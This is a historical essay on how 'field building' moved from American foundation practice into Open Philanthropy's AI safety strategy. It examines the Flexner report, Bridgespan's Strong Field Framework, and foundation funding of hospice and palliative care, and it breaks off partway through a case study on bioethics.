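# "Field building": how a term from American foundations entered effective altruism and AI safety

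## What foundations meant by field building, up to the Strong Field Framework of 2009

Funders use "field building" to mean deliberate work to make a whole field larger, better or better coordinated, rather than support for single projects within it. In adult literacy, for example, a foundation could build the field by paying for the teacher training, research and professional associations that all evening schools draw on, instead of paying for one school.

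The term "field building" is now common in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. By 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder close to that movement and now called Coefficient Giving, was using it for its strategy in AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. American foundations were using the term years earlier. Who used it first is unclear, but it was in print by 2001, and the practice is most of a century older.

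### The practice before the name

*Building a Field* (Cao Yu, Henderson-Frakes and Corral Peña, 2016) begins its account of field building with the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching and its campaign to reform American medical education, which it dates, a little loosely, from 1906. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, the American Medical Association's education council approached the foundation that year, but the trustees did not authorise a study of medical schools until November 1908. The educator Abraham Flexner carried out the study.

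In *Medical Education in the United States and Canada*, Flexner (1910) counted one doctor for every 568 Americans, compared with one for every 2,000 people in Germany, and blamed the surplus on commercial schools that filled their classes by advertising. Nearly half of all the medical schools had incomes below $10,000 a year, the least that Flexner estimated a university could spend to run a single science department properly. The Carnegie-funded report described how an entire profession trained its members and set a standard for the schools, which is why later writers count the campaign as field building.

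Flexner thought only two of the historically Black medical schools, Howard and Meharry, could meet the new requirements, and after 1910 all the others closed. Campbell, Corral and colleagues (2020), in *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates*, calculated that five of the closed schools might have produced between about 27,800 and 35,300 more graduates by 2019. Those totals are probably too high. The five had averaged between 3 and 11 graduates a year, but even the slower of the two growth rates Campbell and colleagues applied to each school was the combined rate for Howard and Meharry. The schools were also short of money, and Black enrolment had begun to fall by 1906. Even so, the reform that raised the profession's standards also made it harder for Black students to enter.

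*Philanthropy as Field Builder*, an undated essay from the Rockefeller Foundation, claims a similar ancestry for the foundation. It starts with a campaign against hookworm in the rural South in 1909. Treated people caught the worm again through bare feet and bad sanitation, so the campaign brought doctors, engineers and local governments together. The essay credits this work with creating the field of public health. It then lists molecular biology (a name coined by Rockefeller's Warren Weaver), area studies and public administration. It also includes the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in their grant proposal. Rockefeller funded the conference although its staff found the subject hard to grasp. The foundation has every reason to find foresight in its own past. The essay is also weak evidence for the history of the term, because it applies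 a modern label to old grants and does not show that anyone at Rockefeller in 1909 talked of building a field.

### The word in print, 2001 to 2005

In 2001 Melinda Fine wrote "What Does Field-Building Mean for Service-Learning Advocates?" for the National Service Learning Partnership, which promoted service learning, a combination of schoolwork and community service. Her title presumably refers to a term these advocates had already met, so "field building" was probably in use before 2001. The Bridgespan Group's *The Strong Field Framework* (2009) cites Fine's paper when it describes a field in the classic sense, such as medicine or law, as consisting of trained people engaged in a specialised practice.

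By 2004 the term was common enough that a series of papers on grantmaking, paid for by five foundations, included the use of ideas in building a field as one of its ten topics. In *Ideas in Philanthropic Field Building*, Hirschhorn and Gilmore (2004) focused on ideas rather than trained practitioners. They argued that ideas, above all moral ideas, drive a field, and that a foundation should look for a programme that combines a moral idea with a practice and a relationship between people. In Big Brothers Big Sisters, the American mentoring charity, the moral idea is that every child should have a caring bond with an adult, the practice is mentoring, and the relationship is that of an older brother or sister. They analysed hospice care in the same way.

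Much of the rest is advice on timing. Hirschhorn and Gilmore say that ideas go from latency to growth, then peak and decline, and they advise programme officers against funding an idea in decline. One sign of a rising idea is that people already spend their own time and money on it, as home-schooling parents did before any foundation took an interest. Hirschhorn and Gilmore call the willingness to work unpaid for a cause "moral currency", and they doubted that a proposed national commission on the pay and training of children's service workers would attract much of it. They also warn that a foundation that champions one moral idea often comes into conflict with another. In child welfare, for example, the claim that children belong with their birth parents has for decades conflicted with the claim that safety comes first.

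This is what practitioners learned from experience, with cases chosen to illustrate it, and nobody could use it to measure whether a field had grown stronger. It also uses "field" in a second sense, closer to the one in physics, to mean the forces that surround a problem and push it one way or another. The 2009 framework does not use the word in that sense.

The most substantial early effort to be called field building was in conflict resolution, the use of negotiation, mediation and diplomacy to bring disputing sides to agreement. The Hewlett Foundation began making grants in this field in 1984. Its history of the grants, written by David Kovick, a fellow at the foundation, is subtitled "Twenty Years of Field-Building" (Hewlett Foundation, 2005). The subtitle does not show that anyone at Hewlett used the term when the grants began.

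The Hewlett Foundation's *Supporting the Study and Practice of Conflict Resolution* reports that the programme made almost 900 grants, totalling $160 million, to more than 320 organisations over twenty years. Together with several other large foundations, Hewlett helped build eighteen university centres to work on theory, organisations for practising mediators, and professional associations to connect them. The foundation explained this as investing in tools for solving a social problem instead of working on the problem directly. From 1992 it turned more towards public policy and international conflicts, and in October 2003 it decided to wind the programme down.

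The last year's grants, a little over $11.2 million, show what field building involved from day to day. Under "field infrastructure", the Hewlett Foundation's annual report for 2004 lists $150,000 for a project whose aims included a canon of negotiation theory, $30,000 for an oral history and intellectual map of the field, and $300,000 to continue an evaluation of environmental conflict resolution. It also lists several small grants for business plans and fundraising plans. In the same report, Hewlett described the field as having reached considerable "acceptance and self-sufficiency". That may be right, but associations that still needed help with their fundraising plans in the final year do not seem wholly self-sufficient. The programme's headline totals cover only money and organisations, so they do not show whether the eighteen university centres led people to settle more disputes or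 to settle them better.

### The Strong Field Framework

The James Irvine Foundation, a Californian grantmaker, asked the more practical question of which part of a field to fund when the field needs strengthening. It took the question to Bridgespan, a nonprofit consultancy that started inside Bain & Company, and published the answer as a toolkit in June 2009.

The Bridgespan Group defined a field as a community of organisations and individuals who work towards a common goal and use common approaches to reach it. It described field building as coordinating their efforts around the goal and creating the conditions they need to succeed, and added that the organisations need not all follow one strategy. It cited as precedents Hewlett's programme, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's work against tobacco, and an Aspen Institute fund that spread good practice among groups supporting very small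 businesses.

The tool lists five components, with questions under each for an assessor to ask people in the field. The first, shared identity, connects the other four. Here the assessor asks whether people see themselves as members of one field and whether they are clear about what they are collectively trying to do. For standards of practice, the assessor asks whether anyone has codified what counts as good work, and whether the field has model programmes, training and some check on quality. For the knowledge base, the assessor asks whether credible research supports the practice, whether experts study it, and whether their findings reach practitioners.

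Leadership and grassroots support covers both influential leaders and a broad base of support among the people with a stake in the work, though a field can have one without the other. The last component, funding and supporting policy, covers whether the field has enough money to reach its goal and whether government rules help or hinder it. The Bridgespan Group conceded in a footnote that some fields can do without grassroots support, as conflict resolution had, so the five components are better read as a checklist than as requirements for every successful field.

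An assessment takes four steps:

1. Define the field: its goal, its approaches, who belongs to it and who is sceptical of it.
2. Plan the research. A funder who only wants to set priorities quickly can manage with 10 to 15 interviews. One who wants the field to share in the resulting strategy should expect 25 to 50, with focus groups and an advisory committee of the field's leaders.
3. Gather the evidence and judge the field's strengths and weaknesses on each of the five components.
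4. Turn the weaknesses into a short list of recommendations, in order of priority, and if useful sort them into near-term and long-term work.

The consultants illustrated the steps with a hypothetical example about early learning, from birth to age five, in the state of Washington. The example lays out strengths, weaknesses and recommendations like findings, so a quick reader could easily mistake it for a real assessment.

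In its first step, the Strong Field Framework advises drawing the field as narrowly as possible, so that its members can be seen to agree. Foster care is too broad by this test, while early childhood education passes because its members agree, relatively speaking, on goals and practices. But in the Washington illustration a few pages later, the same sort of field has no agreed common approach, and its members disagree about how "educational" early learning should be. If common approaches are part of what makes something a field, the definition already assumes much of what the assessment is supposed to find out, and it is hard to say whether Washington has a weak field or no field yet.

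### California's "multiple pathways" schools

Irvine's youth programme wanted more low-income Californians to finish high school on time and earn a further credential by the age of 25. It had settled on an approach called multiple pathways, in which schools teach academic and technical subjects together, usually around one industry such as building design, and add experience in workplaces. The idea grew out of the "career academies" of the 1970s, of which California already had more than 600. After about three years of trial grants, Irvine's staff concluded that the approach would never spread across school districts without a strong field to support it.

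The consultants interviewed more than 60 people, among them teachers, administrators, employers, policymakers, researchers and a few prominent sceptics. They held a focus group of district superintendents and set up a 24-member advisory committee, which helped to plan the research and to draw conclusions from it. This is what they found:

| Component | Strengths | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | People gave consistent accounts of the goals and core elements | No agreement on terms or on details of execution; few saw this as their main field |
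| Standards of practice | Well-known model programmes in single schools | No demonstration across a whole district or county; too few trained teachers |
| Knowledge base | Randomised studies with positive results | Little evidence on how best to deliver each part, or how to measure achievement |
| Leadership and grassroots support | Growing support from district, policy and business leaders | Parents and students still to win over |
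| Funding and supporting policy | Some inventive schools had found ways round the obstacles | School structures and policies got in the way; funding came piecemeal |

The Bridgespan Group judged the field to be at an early stage. It recommended that the field adopt a precise definition of multiple pathways, with a quality-control system to tell faithful versions from loose ones. It also recommended setting up demonstrations across whole districts or counties, and working for more state funding and more favorable state policy.

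The consultants acknowledged that a precise definition might alienate some members, but thought it worth the tradeoff. They may well be right for a school programme that others would copy badly without a definition. But an assessor who later measured agreement within the field would leave out the people the definition had driven away, so agreement can rise simply because dissenters have left. Flexner's standard had affected medical schools in a similar but harsher way.

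### Does a stronger field get better results?

The team developed the framework in California, so its use there is hardly an independent test. They drafted it from existing frameworks before the interviews began and kept refining it as they worked. The published toolkit has no scoring rule, and "early stage" is a judgement that another team might not have reached from the same interviews.

The larger gap is between diagnosing a field's needs and improving outcomes. An assessor can learn from the framework that a field lacks, say, training and a way of sharing research, but a funder who supplies both will not necessarily see more teenagers graduate. The best evidence in the California case comes from the research organisation MDRC, which followed applicants to nine career academies over fifteen years, with a control group. It found that academy students were more likely to complete academic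 and technical courses and to take part in work-based learning. This is good evidence for career academies, but it doesn't show whether strengthening the field around them would have effects of its own.

The toolkit's precedents, Hewlett, tobacco and the Aspen fund, do not close the gap, because the consultants took each description from the funder's or the programme's own publications. Causation could also run the other way, since money, prominent leaders and helpful laws tend to come to causes that are already winning. A successful field would therefore probably score well on the five components even if they had done little to produce its success.

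Lucy Bernholz, a philanthropy consultant, raised a related concern at about the same time in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. Bernholz had read reports on fields as different as women's studies, microfinance and conflict resolution, and found that they almost always recommended building infrastructure, intermediaries, networks and standards. She asked whether all fields really need the same things, in the 1960s and in the 2000s alike, and if so, why people keep commissioning studies to find out. The Strong Field Framework is a partial answer, since its purpose is to help a funder identify what a given field lacks, but the list of possible answers is still fixed before the first interview.

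The best-documented programme that drew on the framework is the Strong Field Project, which the Blue Shield of California Foundation ran from 2010 for organisations working against domestic violence in the state. The foundation first spent a year on research and found that shelters lived from crisis to crisis and competed for public money, and that their leaders had developed a "fortress mentality". The project had three parts: an 18-month leadership course for three groups of twenty people, grants to help organisations improve their management, and conferences and training to connect them. Its core components cost $15.2 million. Cao Yu and colleagues describe the 2009 framework as one of several sources of ideas, so the project's results are only indirect evidence about the framework.

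By its own measures, the project did fairly well. The evaluators interviewed 316 people over five years, surveyed the field and assessed 60 leaders before and after the course. The share with a role in state-level leadership rose from 20 to 40 per cent in the first group and from 20 to 63 per cent in the third. In groups of twenty, that is a rise from about four people to eight, and from four to twelve or thirteen. Members of the third group, several of whom had known none of the others, all reported connections with one another by the end, as would be expected after eighteen months on a course together. Organisations with grants reported better use of systems and data. The project made limited progress on diversity and cultural competence, and fell short in getting leaders to shape and coordinate a common policy agenda. The field also lacked a fully shared vision when the project ended,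 which matters because shared identity is supposed to hold the other four components together.

The article's findings warrant some caution. Two of its three authors came from the firm that Blue Shield hired as evaluator, and the third was the foundation's own programme officer. Cao Yu, in a note for other evaluators, described working with several dozen staff, partners and advisers to settle the project's logic model, the chart of aims and outcomes against which the firm then measured progress. They revised the chart in 2011 and again in 2012. This is a sensible way to run a programme, but it makes the programme harder to test. Much of the evidence is self-reported by participants, and the article has no comparison figures for similar leaders who did not take the course.

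Cao Yu and colleagues report no effect on rates of domestic violence, which strengthening the field was meant to reduce. It would be unfair to expect an effect from a few years of leadership training in a state the size of California. They also note that relatively few comprehensive evaluations of field building exist. After another six months of study, the Bridgespan Group (2020) itself wrote that few field-building efforts were achieving impact at scale, partly because funders' usual practices did not match what fields needed.

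## Hospice and palliative care: a field that foundations helped to build

Foundations and their advisers often cite end-of-life care in the United States as a case where field building worked. Hospice care, for people near death, aims at comfort and dignity instead of cure. Palliative care relieves the suffering of serious illness at any stage, including while doctors are still trying to cure it. In 1970 the country had no modern hospice. By 2009 its hospices cared for about 1.5 million patients a year, and nearly a third of its hospitals reported a palliative care programme.

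The funders wrote or paid for most histories of this growth, and these tend to be generous to the foundation behind them. An exception is Bridgespan Group's *Hospice and Palliative Care* (2017), but it draws partly on interviews with a former funder and a leading grantee. It also came out eight years after the Strong Field Framework, so Bridgespan did not use it as evidence when building the framework.

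### From London to Connecticut

In 1963 Cicely Saunders, a British doctor who had also been a nurse and a social worker, lectured at Yale on care for the terminally ill. Four years later she founded St Christopher's Hospice in London, which combined research on pain with attention to patients' emotional and spiritual needs. Florence Wald, the dean of Yale's nursing school, went to work there as an ordinary nurse in 1968. She and colleagues then set up Hospice, Inc., to build a similar hospice in Connecticut.

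According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which holds the Commonwealth Fund's records, several major foundations gave Hospice, Inc. nothing. In 1972 the Commonwealth Fund, another foundation, offered it $10,000 for staff and office costs if it could raise about as much elsewhere, which it did from individual donors. The Fund then gave $100,000 for two years of planning. Its vice president, Robert Glaser, had argued for the grant, and when he moved to the Kaiser Family Foundation he found another $125,000 there. The Connecticut hospice began work in 1973 or 1974, depending on the account, and dedicated its own building in 1980.

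The Archive Center seems to give the Commonwealth Fund too much credit when it says that the movement has grown to more than 4,500 hospices "thanks to" the Fund's early support, which came to $110,000. The Fund probably got the Connecticut hospice started sooner, since few others would pay. But thousands of hospices also needed their running costs covered, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, did that.

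American hospices formed a national organisation in 1978, published common standards the next year and campaigned for Medicare to pay for their care. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation supported the campaign, while the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and others paid for studies of demonstration hospices, which suggested that hospice care might save money. Congress approved the Medicare hospice benefit in 1982. But to use it, patients had to give up treatment aimed at a cure, so it did little for the many seriously ill people still receiving treatment in hospital.

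### The trial that found no effect

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which works on health, first tried to help these hospital patients with a single well-defined remedy, in a project called the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments (SUPPORT). The research and its publicity cost $31 million, according to *Death Is Certain. Strategy Isn't*, a case study that the foundation commissioned (Patrizi, Thompson and Spector, 2008).

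In its first phase, researchers observed 4,301 hospital patients with life-threatening conditions. Doctors often did not know whether a patient wanted resuscitation. Most of those who died in hospital spent most of their last days on ventilators in intensive care. Their families reported that more than half of the patients who were not comatose were in substantial pain.

The second phase was a controlled trial, with 2,652 patients in the experimental group and a comparison group of similar size. Doctors treating patients in the experimental group received statistical forecasts of each patient's chance of death or severe disability. Specially trained nurses talked with the patients and their families and told the doctors their wishes, which the doctors also received in writing. This information was meant to change the doctors' decisions, but it did not. *A controlled trial to improve care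 for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (1995) reported that the intervention "failed to improve care or patient outcomes".

The foundation had already prepared a press campaign to announce a success. Its president, Steven Schroeder, refocused it on how deep-rooted the problem was, and the findings made front pages across the country. *Legacy of SUPPORT 15 Years Later*, a post on the clinicians' blog GeriPal, also credits the negative result with spurring efforts to improve care.

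Staff spent about two years working out what to fund next, in what one executive called "a collective head scratch", meeting doctors, nurses and people from the hospice movement. They came to think that information alone would not change the habits doctors had learned in medical schools and hospitals where dying patients got little attention. Schroeder wanted "simultaneous work on multiple fronts".

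This was a reasonable lesson to draw from the trial, but not the only one. *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* considers eleven explanations for the failure, and only one is that improving individual decisions was the wrong model. Others are that staff may not have carried out the intervention as designed, that doctors may have found the nurses too easy to ignore, and that the project may have needed more years in each hospital. If any of these was right, it might have made sense for the next grant to fund a better version of the same intervention.

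### From scholars to hospitals

By then there was a second large funder, the financier George Soros, who had started the Project on Death in America through his Open Society Institute in October 1994, partly because of how his own parents had died. This was a year before the SUPPORT trial's results were published, so the published results can hardly have prompted the project, but its director, the neurologist Kathleen Foley, counted the trial's first phase among the reasons for it. According to the Open Society Institute's *Transforming the Culture of Dying*, the project made $45 million in grants over nine years, more than half of it for professional development.

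The best-known part of the project supported 87 faculty scholars, at a cost of $13.4 million. Each received up to $76,500 a year for two years for a project in research, teaching, clinical care or advocacy, along with training and contact with the other scholars. Foley called this an "elite strategy". Doctors listen mainly to other doctors, so the project looked for people who could gain standing in medical schools and change them from inside.

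The scholars later won more than $113 million for work in the field and published more than 2,000 contributions to books and journals. It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the awards, because the project chose outstanding people and the institute does not compare them with similar people who missed out. Twenty of the scholars also took major roles in Robert Wood Johnson Foundation programmes, so some of the $113 million probably came from that foundation.

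Scholars who could teach palliative care still needed medical schools that wanted to offer it. In 1998 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation gave the National Board of Medical Examiners $98,000 to strengthen the end-of-life content of the licensing exams it writes. The staff reasoned that schools would teach what the exams tested. They expected this to create a need for textbooks, for research to support them, and for qualified teachers, whom schools would have to hire. Another grant paid for a review of the leading textbooks, and by 2001, 40 per cent of the publishers and editors surveyed said they had added material.

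A more direct approach cost $6.5 million and was less successful. The foundation paid the American Medical Association to train some doctors who would then train all the other practising doctors in the country. In 2003 the programme reported 1,500 trainers and extrapolated that they had reached 300,000 people, but nobody had checked that figure. About half of the trainers surveyed in 2000 said that doctors made up less than a third of the people they taught.

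The two funders differed on whether palliative care should become a medical specialty. Foley thought other doctors would not take it seriously unless it did. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation took no position because it feared dividing medicine further, but it helped pay for the certification exam and training standards that a specialty would need. The American Board of Medical Specialties recognised hospice and palliative medicine in 2006, and 1,271 doctors earned certificates through the specialty's first exam in 2008.

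Hospitals also had to want palliative care. In 1999 the foundation made its first grant to the Center to Advance Palliative Care, which Diane Meier, one of the Soros scholars, ran at Mount Sinai in New York. Meier made a financial case to hospital executives. Hospitals were usually paid a set amount based on the patient's diagnosis, so they lost money on very long stays. Meier estimated that one patient who stayed for sixty days took up a bed that 23 others could have used. A palliative care team could shorten some of these stays by helping families and doctors agree on what to do next. Meier also offered overworked doctors help with family meetings, and she stopped talking about a "good death" because few patients think of themselves as dying.

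The number of hospitals with palliative care programmes nearly doubled, from 632 in 2000 to 1,240 in 2005, before palliative care became a specialty. This does not quite fit the usual sequence, in which scholars produce evidence and standards, the subject becomes a specialty, and hospitals then adopt it. Earlier training and voluntary certification may have helped, but Meier's financial case looks like a better explanation. Publicity may also have played a part, since the centre received more than 1,200 enquiries from hospitals after a television series on dying that the foundation had funded.

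### What the foundation planned

Between 1996 and 2005 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation made 337 grants for end-of-life care, worth $169.9 million. The Philanthropy Roundtable gives the figure as more than $170 million and the last year as 2006, but the lower total comes from a review of the grants themselves. These were the largest programmes, with the two efforts at medical training for comparison:

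| Programme | Cost | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Last Acts, a national coalition and publicity campaign, with related grants | $54.5 million | Wide press coverage, but some of those interviewed thought its goals vague |
| Palliative care in hospitals | $29.1 million | The number of hospital programmes nearly doubled in five years |
| Promoting Excellence, 26 trial services | $19.8 million | All but two continued in some form; little data on patients |
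| Coalitions in 23 states | $15.8 million | Five made significant progress |
| Reform of medical education | $8.8 million | New exam questions, teaching materials and training posts |
| Training for practising doctors | $6.5 million | A curriculum that others adopted; far short of its target |

The foundation asked Patrizi's team to leave Last Acts largely out of the review, and the team interviewed no Last Acts grantees. Nearly a third of the money therefore received no close scrutiny.

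The staff planned the reform of medical education fairly carefully, working out with Foley and other doctors how each change should create demand for the next. Much of the rest of the programme was not planned this way. Last Acts began in 1995, two years before the foundation settled on its three broad objectives. The foundation's aims for hospitals and other institutions did not become more specific until late 1999, after more than 50 grants and almost $23 million. The hospital centres, later the most admired part of the programme, began as places to train young doctors.

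Patrizi and colleagues write that the foundation really had two strategies, each belonging to a different programme officer. One aimed to change individuals and the other to change systems, and the team had no leader who could choose between them. They wrote in 2008 that "to some extent, the best work was happenstance".

Three years later, the same evaluators retold the story for the public in *Improving Care at the End of Life* (Patrizi, Thompson and Spector, 2011). This version kept the uncertainty after SUPPORT but left out the rivalry between the two officers and most of the criticism of the coalitions. In the preface, Risa Lavizzo-Mourey, then the foundation's president, says that nobody had designed the work as a strategy from the beginning. Yet a list of key people at the back describes one of the officers as "chief architect of its $200 million national strategy".

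The 2011 account also lists the elements of a field, and they overlap heavily with the Strong Field Framework's five components. This overlap is weak support for the framework, because the framework was already two years old and may have influenced the list.

There is somewhat better evidence that Open Society was building a field on purpose. It spent most of the project's money on people and training, and its 2004 report describes the last three years as "building a sustainable field of palliative care". Even so, the project's first call for proposals covered seven areas, including the arts and the history of dying. Foley told the journalist Elizabeth Rubin, in *Inside the Archives*, that they had been "deliberately building a field of expertise", but she said this more than twenty years later.

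### How much of the growth was due to the funders?

Foundations probably did not contribute very much to the spread of hospices after 1982. The number of hospice programmes grew from 3,300 in 2003 to about 5,000 in 2009, mostly after the Soros project had closed and while the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation was leaving the field or had left it. The Bridgespan Group itself treats Medicare payment as the economic model that let hospice spread. The rise of for-profit hospices, which worried Foley, also suggests that payment drove the growth, since companies expand where they can count on being paid.

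The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had mostly passed over hospices because it thought they stood outside mainstream medicine. This caused a rift with some hospice supporters. The Philanthropy Roundtable therefore credits the foundation with something that was not its main aim when it writes that the foundation's money "cemented" the hospice movement nationally.

The case for crediting the funders is stronger in hospitals, where Medicare had no equivalent of the hospice benefit. The leadership centres that Meier's organisation set up trained 572 hospital teams, and 88 per cent of them started a programme within two years. Many of those hospitals must already have been considering one, or they would not have sent a team. Public payment rules mattered here too, because Meier's financial argument depended on them. An ageing population meant more people with long illnesses, which helps to explain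 why patient numbers grew in both kinds of care, but ageing is too slow to explain why the number of hospital programmes doubled in five years. None of the funders' accounts includes an estimate of how many programmes would have opened without the grants.

Some of the figures are also questionable. Bridgespan says that hospices now support a majority of dying patients, based on the more than 1.5 million people they served in 2013, a number equal to almost 60 per cent of all deaths. But some of those patients left hospice alive or lived into the next year. In 2009, when hospices had a similar number of patients, 41 per cent of Americans who died were in hospice care. Foley credits Meier's centre with raising the share of hospitals offering palliative care, among those with more than 50 beds, from zero to over 75 per cent, although 632 hospitals already had programmes in the year after the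 centre's first grant. The number of doctors certified between 1996 and 2006 is more than 2,800 in the 2008 case study but more than 2,100 in the 2011 retrospective.

An unnamed interviewee told the evaluators, "Few foundations can say they built a field of medicine", and the Philanthropy Roundtable attributes the line to an "expert observer". Of the 63 people the evaluators interviewed outside the foundation, 31 were its grantees.

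The growth of palliative care does not by itself show that people die better. *Palliative care reduces emergency room visits and total hospital days* cites several reports that palliative care improves symptoms and psychological health in people with advanced cancer, which is a good reason to expand it. But the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation never required reliable data on patients across its programme, and it did not repeat the SUPPORT survey to see whether hospital care had improved. In 2008 Patrizi and colleagues concluded that "we still do not know whether Americans die any better".

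### When the funders left

The Project on Death in America closed at the end of 2003 because Soros was reorganising his foundations, and the institute said that the project had not achieved its goal. The project's staff spent the last year preparing for the exit, giving $1.2 million to the main association of palliative care doctors and another $800,000 in smaller grants, mostly to professional bodies that could carry on the work. The institute thought it was leaving "a vibrant but still fragile field".

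The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation cut back at the same time. Lavizzo-Mourey later called this a mistake that a challenge grant had only partly made up for. No other foundation took their place in the next few years. Most foundation grants for end-of-life care in 2004 and 2005 were under $25,000. The Kornfeld Foundation, the most committed remaining funder, had put about $3 million into faculty scholars over seven years.

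Clinical care held up well, because by then hospitals had their own reasons to pay for it. By 2008 about 1,300 hospitals had palliative care programmes, and fellowship programmes for doctors rose from 56 in 2007 to 74 in 2010. Research was much more vulnerable. Palliative care received only 0.1 per cent of the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, between 2001 and 2005, and a quarter of the research published from 2003 to 2005 had no outside grant. Sean Morrison, one of the Soros scholars, later founded a centre that has supported new researchers with philanthropic money for fifteen years. According to *The ASCENT Consortium*, the National Institutes of Health made their largest single investment in the subject in August 2025.

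## How Open Philanthropy took up the idea and then the term, 2012 to 2018

GiveWell, which evaluates charities and advises donors, turned to the history of foundations when it set up GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. It reasoned that anyone who wants to know what kinds of giving might work in future should look at what has worked in the past, as the historian Benjamin Soskis (2015) explains in *An Update on Open Philanthropy’s History of Philanthropy Project*.

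### Lessons from a casebook

Most of the books on philanthropy that GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky found were how-to guides. The main exception was a casebook of 100 successful foundation projects since 1900, a companion to Joel Fleishman's book *The Foundation*. In *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, Karnofsky (2012) picked the 14 cases he found most impressive. Nine of them dated from before 1950, although 78 of the 100 came later. He thought this might be because governments had since moved into schools and health care, leaving funders fewer obvious gaps to fill.

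He was surprised by how often foundations had shaped what universities taught, especially in graduate programmes. They had usually got universities to do what they wanted, though the long-run benefits were less clear. He saw many well-chosen causes but few, if any, clever strategies within a cause, and his intuition was that the choice of sector matters most. The Strong Field Framework assumes that choice has already been made.

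The term "field building" does not appear in the post. Karnofsky mainly complained that the casebook left out failures, so a reader couldn't tell which methods usually work. He also thought it gave funders too much credit, for example by linking Rockefeller's population research to the later slowdown in population growth.

GiveWell then commissioned Soskis to look for better histories. Soskis (2013, *GiveWell Project Review*) reported that the vast majority of sources did not rigorously examine whether the giving had made a difference. The accompanying *GiveWell Annotated Bibliography* (Soskis, 2013) includes a history of the hospice movement that Fleishman had cited in a case study of the Commonwealth Fund. Soskis could not find the Fund in the book's index, and philanthropy barely seemed to figure in the story. This is another reason to doubt that thousands of hospices exist "thanks to"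 the Fund.

The bibliography also covers an article by the sociologist Tim Bartley on how foundations helped create the field of forest certification in the 1990s, as an alternative to timber boycotts. Soskis describes the article as mainly about "field-creation". By May 2013, therefore, GiveWell had encountered the idea that foundations can create a field, if only through one entry in a long list.

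### The tobacco programme

In 2013 GiveWell was also asking whether philanthropy could change government policy. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* discusses the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's work against smoking, which the Bridgespan Group had cited as a precedent in 2009. In a programme that began in 1991, the foundation paid for research on how policy affects smoking, supported early-career researchers, created the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and indirectly supported lobbying in the states. By 1993 it was spending about $20 million a year, but neither policy nor smoking rates seem to have improved much until after 1996. This work was field building, though the post does not use the term.

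Karnofsky then made a rough estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness. The foundation spent about $700 million in total. If that reduced the number of smokers by 10 million, the cost was about $70 per person. GiveWell's top charity at the time cost about $80 for each year of life gained. If smoking takes several years off a person's life, the tobacco programme would look like better value.

The 10 million is a round figure within the foundation's own estimate of 5.3 to 14.2 million. The low end gives a cost of about $132 per person and the high end about $49, and either would compare well with the top charity. The larger uncertainty is how much of the decline in smoking to credit to the foundation. If it was responsible for only a tenth of the 10 million, the cost rises to $700 per person. Karnofsky had not checked the figures. He wanted to show that policy work could compete with GiveWell's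 best charities if claims like these were true, and wrote that he didn't mean to praise the programme. He also warned that the most prominent claims of this kind were generally the hardest to assess.

### From criminal justice to AI

Open Philanthropy used the wording in November 2014, in plans unrelated to AI. Its *Writeups for Nov. 10 meeting* proposed grants to institutions that would "build the field of criminal justice reform over time" instead of pursuing quick policy victories. Most of the grants would cover general running costs rather than particular campaigns. By then the staff had spoken to between 100 and 200 experts on criminal justice, and they listed the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations among the existing funders. They may well have picked up the phrase from people involved in criminal justice reform.

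People working on AI safety had their own reasons to talk about fields. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a nonprofit then working on open technical problems in AI safety. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) called launching a new field "a team effort" shared with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and others. It credited these partners with, among other things, "pitching the field to grantmakers".

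Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016. That May, Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that philanthropy is especially good at giving steady support "as fields and institutions grow". His main near-term goal was to get more people, particularly those with technical backgrounds, thinking about how to reduce the risks. He thought a growing field could be useful later even if its first research was not. The grants he had in mind included academic centres, requests for proposals, workshops and "pipeline building", which meant fellowships and similar programmes for people who would understand both AI research and its risks.

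The plan is plainly to build a field, but again the term "field building" does not appear. Karnofsky added that the staff were still looking for past cases in which philanthropists had helped technical fields grow. The staff had therefore listed the kinds of grant they wanted to make before finishing this historical research.

### Muehlhauser's case studies

Luke Muehlhauser did that research for Open Philanthropy in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories. He chose his cases mostly because they resembled the young field of AI risk as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and because good sources were available.

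Bioethics is the case he studied most closely. Until the 1960s Americans generally treated doctors as the authorities on medical ethics. Then new techniques such as heart transplants, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians, philosophers and other scholars began to study these questions full time. When courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, these "bioethicists" were ready.

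Philanthropists paid for much of the early work in bioethics. The Rockefeller Foundation gave substantial initial funding to the Hastings Center, the field's first major institute, which ran workshops, hosted visiting scholars and published what became the leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation funded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971, and within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Early hires at the institute wrote the Belmont Report and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, two of the field's most influential texts. The Kennedy Foundation also supported medical ethics programmes at Harvard and the University of Wisconsin. Muehlhauser estimates that the early funders gave $10 million to $20 million in total from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

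In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools required one in the first two years, and in 2008 all 59 schools in another survey required coursework in bioethics. Muehlhauser takes these figures from the historian Robert Baker. According to Baker, publishers had no market for medical ethics textbooks until schools began to require the subject, and the bioethicists' ideas filled the new courses because *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* was already available.

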